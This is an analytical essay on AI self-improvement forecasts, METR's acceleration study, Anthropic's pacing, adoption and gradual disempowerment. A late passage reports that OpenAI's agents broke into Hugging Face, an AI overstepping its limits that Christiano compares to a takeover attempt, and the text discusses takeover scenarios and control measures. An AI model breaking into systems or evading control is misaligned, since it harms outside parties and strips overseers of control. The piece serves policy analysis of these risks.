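Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research input. That doubling of input leads to r further doublings of efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if r is greater than 1, and more time if r is less than 1.

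The table assumes that twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With r at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years. Something would have to slow the process before then, but efficiency could rise enormously first.

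AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a more general condition. The loop sustains itself if

r × s × c > 1

where c is how strongly AI capability responds to software efficiency, and s is how strongly research effort responds to AI capability. Both are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1 percent.

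They estimate that r is about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. Their value for c implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop would then sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point rise in the index from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. At the start, nobody had shown clearly that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below 15 percent, and that fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop was not strong enough to sustain itself but appeared to be getting stronger.

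The gain per point averages 9 percent but may have risen recently. If the first eight points brought 3 percent each, the last eight must have brought about 15 percent each to reach the same fourfold gain, and the loop would already be at the threshold. Staff estimates have risen since, and The Indian Express reports that their October estimate of 12 times was double the one they gave a few months earlier. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence.

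A loop can also speed up progress a lot without sustaining itself. Suppose extra hiring speeds up progress by one unit, and each gain produces another half as large. The total gain is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if the company stopped adding people and chips.

Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short-lived gain a growth spurt. Experiments also need computing power and data, which AI researchers can't produce by thinking faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck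 in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the question had changed several times during the study.

Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to occur mostly in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. If so, the risk from hacking could grow quickly while the risk from engineered viruses grows much less, because making viruses depends on slow laboratory work.

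### The AI Futures Project and "AI 2027"

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who gave two of the highest risk estimates among Carlsmith's reviewers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells the story of a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. In one of the story's two endings, the company races ahead and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, people slow down in time to keep control.

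The title *AI 2027* caused some confusion. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level general AI, but their medians were later because they also gave some weight to dates far in the future. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*50*, 2026) that they had chosen a detailed story over a vaguer one that was more likely to come true, because a vague story gives readers less to test.

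The project's forecasts use a computer model built around several milestones:

- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

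The model starts from forecasts of computing power and staff numbers. Effective compute determines how capable AI is, and therefore how much programming it can do and how good its "research taste" is, meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running. These abilities, the human researchers and the chips available for experiments together determine the speed of software progress. Better software raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats. In August 2026 the project updated the model to include the time needed to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better software, which made the fastest transitions less likely.

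The hardest input to choose is how capable an Automated Coder must be. The project first based this on METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what length of task would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other methods. One extends the relationship between AI capability and the leading company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extends the speed-up that AI gives programmers:

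months until Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Here u is the speed-up today and U is the speed-up at the milestone. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so u − 1 measures the help AI adds. The number of months that help takes to double is d. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. With these values, AI's help has to double about 4.2 times, which takes 21 months and puts the milestone in the spring of 2028.

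| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

All the values in the table have some support. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 4 in April, while an experiment by METR suggested one between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because keen AI users were less willing to take part. The forecasters found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But they had chosen the inputs themselves, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

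### How the forecasts have held up

In August the project also graded *AI 2027* and found that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. It considered the section on automated programming in early 2026 very accurate. The scenario was also about right that the leading Chinese company would be six months behind. But it wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, and American developers had weaker security than OpenBrain. The largest numerical miss was on how important the public would think AI was. Because the project graded its own forecast, it had some freedom in choosing the measures, but it published its misses along with its successes.

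The forecasts have changed a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only even odds that the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. METR then published a study of Anthropic, tentatively estimating that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4 percent.

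By this measure, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Using several methods, the forecasters now all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
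| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use only runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from the same company over the same few months. The February date is the weakest estimate. So few of the model's runs matched the actual result that the model may be wrong in some basic way, and keeping only the runs that happened to match doesn't correct the mistake. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

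METR's figure is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.4-fold increase, it sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. METR warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and so may overstate progress, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

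The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, which seems reasonable given the evidence. Such a forecast can move by a year or more after one study, so it is a good reason to prepare early but not to rely on a plan that works only if the date is right.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in the most advanced models and when almost everybody has access to it. In 2025 she argued that governments can't contain such an ability permanently, because it becomes cheaper every year, and should use the buffer to prepare. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, training that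 costs $300 million today would cost about $11 million in three years, even if chips didn't get cheaper.

Much of the buffer depends on how soon open-weight models catch up, since nobody can withdraw them or monitor their use. The AI Futures Project puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones on the Epoch index. Amodei thinks the lead is 6 to 12 months at best, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so these figures are a rough guide to the open-weight lag, though theft could shorten it to almost nothing.

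Faster progress may also shrink the buffer. Followers who are seven months behind today might stay seven months behind, or they might stay one doubling behind, which would be only four months at the faster pace. In a hypothetical case, the ability is three doublings away, and defences against it, such as vaccines and repairs to vulnerable software, will take 18 months from today.

| | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months, lag stays at 7 months | Every 4 months, lag stays at one doubling |
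|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model has the ability | Month 21 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Open-weight model has it | Month 28 | Month 19 | Month 16 |
| Defences are ready | 10 months before open weights | 1 month before | 2 months after |

In the virus example, open weights brought the yearly chance of a release to 9.6 percent. At that rate, two unprotected months carry a risk of about 1.7 percent. Suppose the defences took 24 months, with the same ability and the same attackers in every column. In the first column, the defences would still be ready in time. In the last, the world would be unprotected for eight months, with a risk of about 6.5 percent.

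In practice, safeguards vary widely in how long they take. Protecting a single closed model can take months, as when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Laws take longer, and New York's RAISE Act, enacted in 2025, takes effect in January 2027. A four-month doubling time allows three doublings in a year.

Forecasters rarely estimate the probability of catastrophe for a given pace of AI development, but Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has done so in a personal capacity. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Because his estimate assumes both speed and carelessness, it doesn't show how much slowing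 down alone would reduce the risk.

### Amodei's case for buying time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips.

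In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei thinks the chance of disaster from building AI is not fixed but depends on how carefully people build it, and that they can make it very small. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and because the benefits of AI are large. But he believes progress must be slow enough for people to make good choices.

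In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic first wants to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of the delay.

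Better protection of the weights also helps to preserve the adaptation buffer, because a thief who copies a model gets its abilities at once. The six-week delay is short, about a third of a doubling if capability doubles every four months. Amodei calls six weeks a lot in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Because they are so close, a rival could reach a dangerous ability at about the same time, so one company's delay may not change when the world first faces it.

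Anthropic is trying a rule that it won't use a new frontier model for 14 days in research that makes later models more capable, though safety research may go ahead. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on AI that builds AI, which would require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days so that people can study each model before developers use it to build the next.

METR's study allows a rough estimate of how much waiting to use each new model would slow development. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, about one every six weeks. If developing each model required full use of the one before, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by a third, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it two and a half to three times as long. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using an older model during the wait.

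Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original start date and won't see the new one, and the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month in the document it filed in October for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something, since a false statement in that filing would carry legal risk. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better.

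Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it can be, or how he would discover that he was wrong. As in Gan's analysis of slowdowns, extra weeks lower the risk only if they lead to safeguards that work.

### Slow adoption as a safeguard

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption that capability leads quickly to danger. They compare AI to electricity, which changed the world over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Similarly, companies have to turn new AI methods into products, and customers have to change their habits and rules to use them. Adoption is even slower in areas where mistakes can kill people.

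They also argue that a capable system gains power only if people give it some. An organisation can monitor an AI system, limit what it can access, and require a person to approve important steps. Because they expect these controls to develop alongside adoption, they recommend making society more resilient rather than trying to keep the technology in few hands. This advice fits the idea of an adaptation buffer, although they expect the buffer to be much longer than the AI Futures Project does.

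Evidence from ordinary businesses in 2026 supports models in which AI takes time to change most firms. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, so some customers are adopting AI very fast, but most firms haven't yet changed much.

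AI developers are the important exception to slow adoption. They can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is trained, without waiting for a product or a customer. By Anthropic's own count, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to slow the feedback loop. Criminals can also adopt AI quickly, because they don't have to wait for regulators or redesign factories.

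The year's incidents give mixed evidence about control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anybody had adopted the model for ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products, which OpenAI wasn't using in its research environment, might well have stopped them. People contained the attack, and the damage was far from catastrophic. But Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. He says the main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

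These incidents undermine the expectation that developers will have controls in place before they need them, though the incidents don't show that control will fail as models improve.

### Harm without a dangerous threshold

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even slow adoption of AI could end in catastrophe. They point out that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that ruins its people loses most of its income and may lose the army's obedience. If AI did the work, generated most of the tax revenue and ran the army, the government could neglect people with little harm to itself.

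This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies replace some employees because their competitors do, and ministries hand over some decisions to AI because it makes them faster and better. These changes reinforce one another. For example, people with less income have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to get laws passed that would protect their income. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could eventually become irreversible, which would make it an existential catastrophe by the same standard as Carlsmith's scenario.

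Suppose that every year institutions hand over to AI 5 percent of the decisions people still make. After 14 years people would make about half of the decisions they made at the start, and after 45 years about a tenth. No single year would look like a disaster, so it is unclear which event a yearly probability of catastrophe would refer to. A capability threshold might not help either, because the harm could come from many systems that were each judged safe.

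The evidence from 2026 suggests that this process has barely begun in most workplaces. If nine in ten executives see no effect on employment, their companies still need people. Change is again fastest at the AI developers, and even there METR found that human researchers remained in control. The Hugging Face breach is little evidence for or against the theory, because it was sudden and people noticed it.

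A critic can object that people will see their influence shrinking and vote to stop it, as they have with earlier concentrations of economic power. Kulveit and colleagues worry that voters might act only after governments no longer depended on them. Nobody can test that claim yet, but some early signs of shrinking influence are measurable, such as the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of tax revenue that comes from workers. Neither Anthropic's risk reports nor OpenAI's thresholds are designed to track these shares, and a wait of 60 to 90 days between models would hardly affect them.
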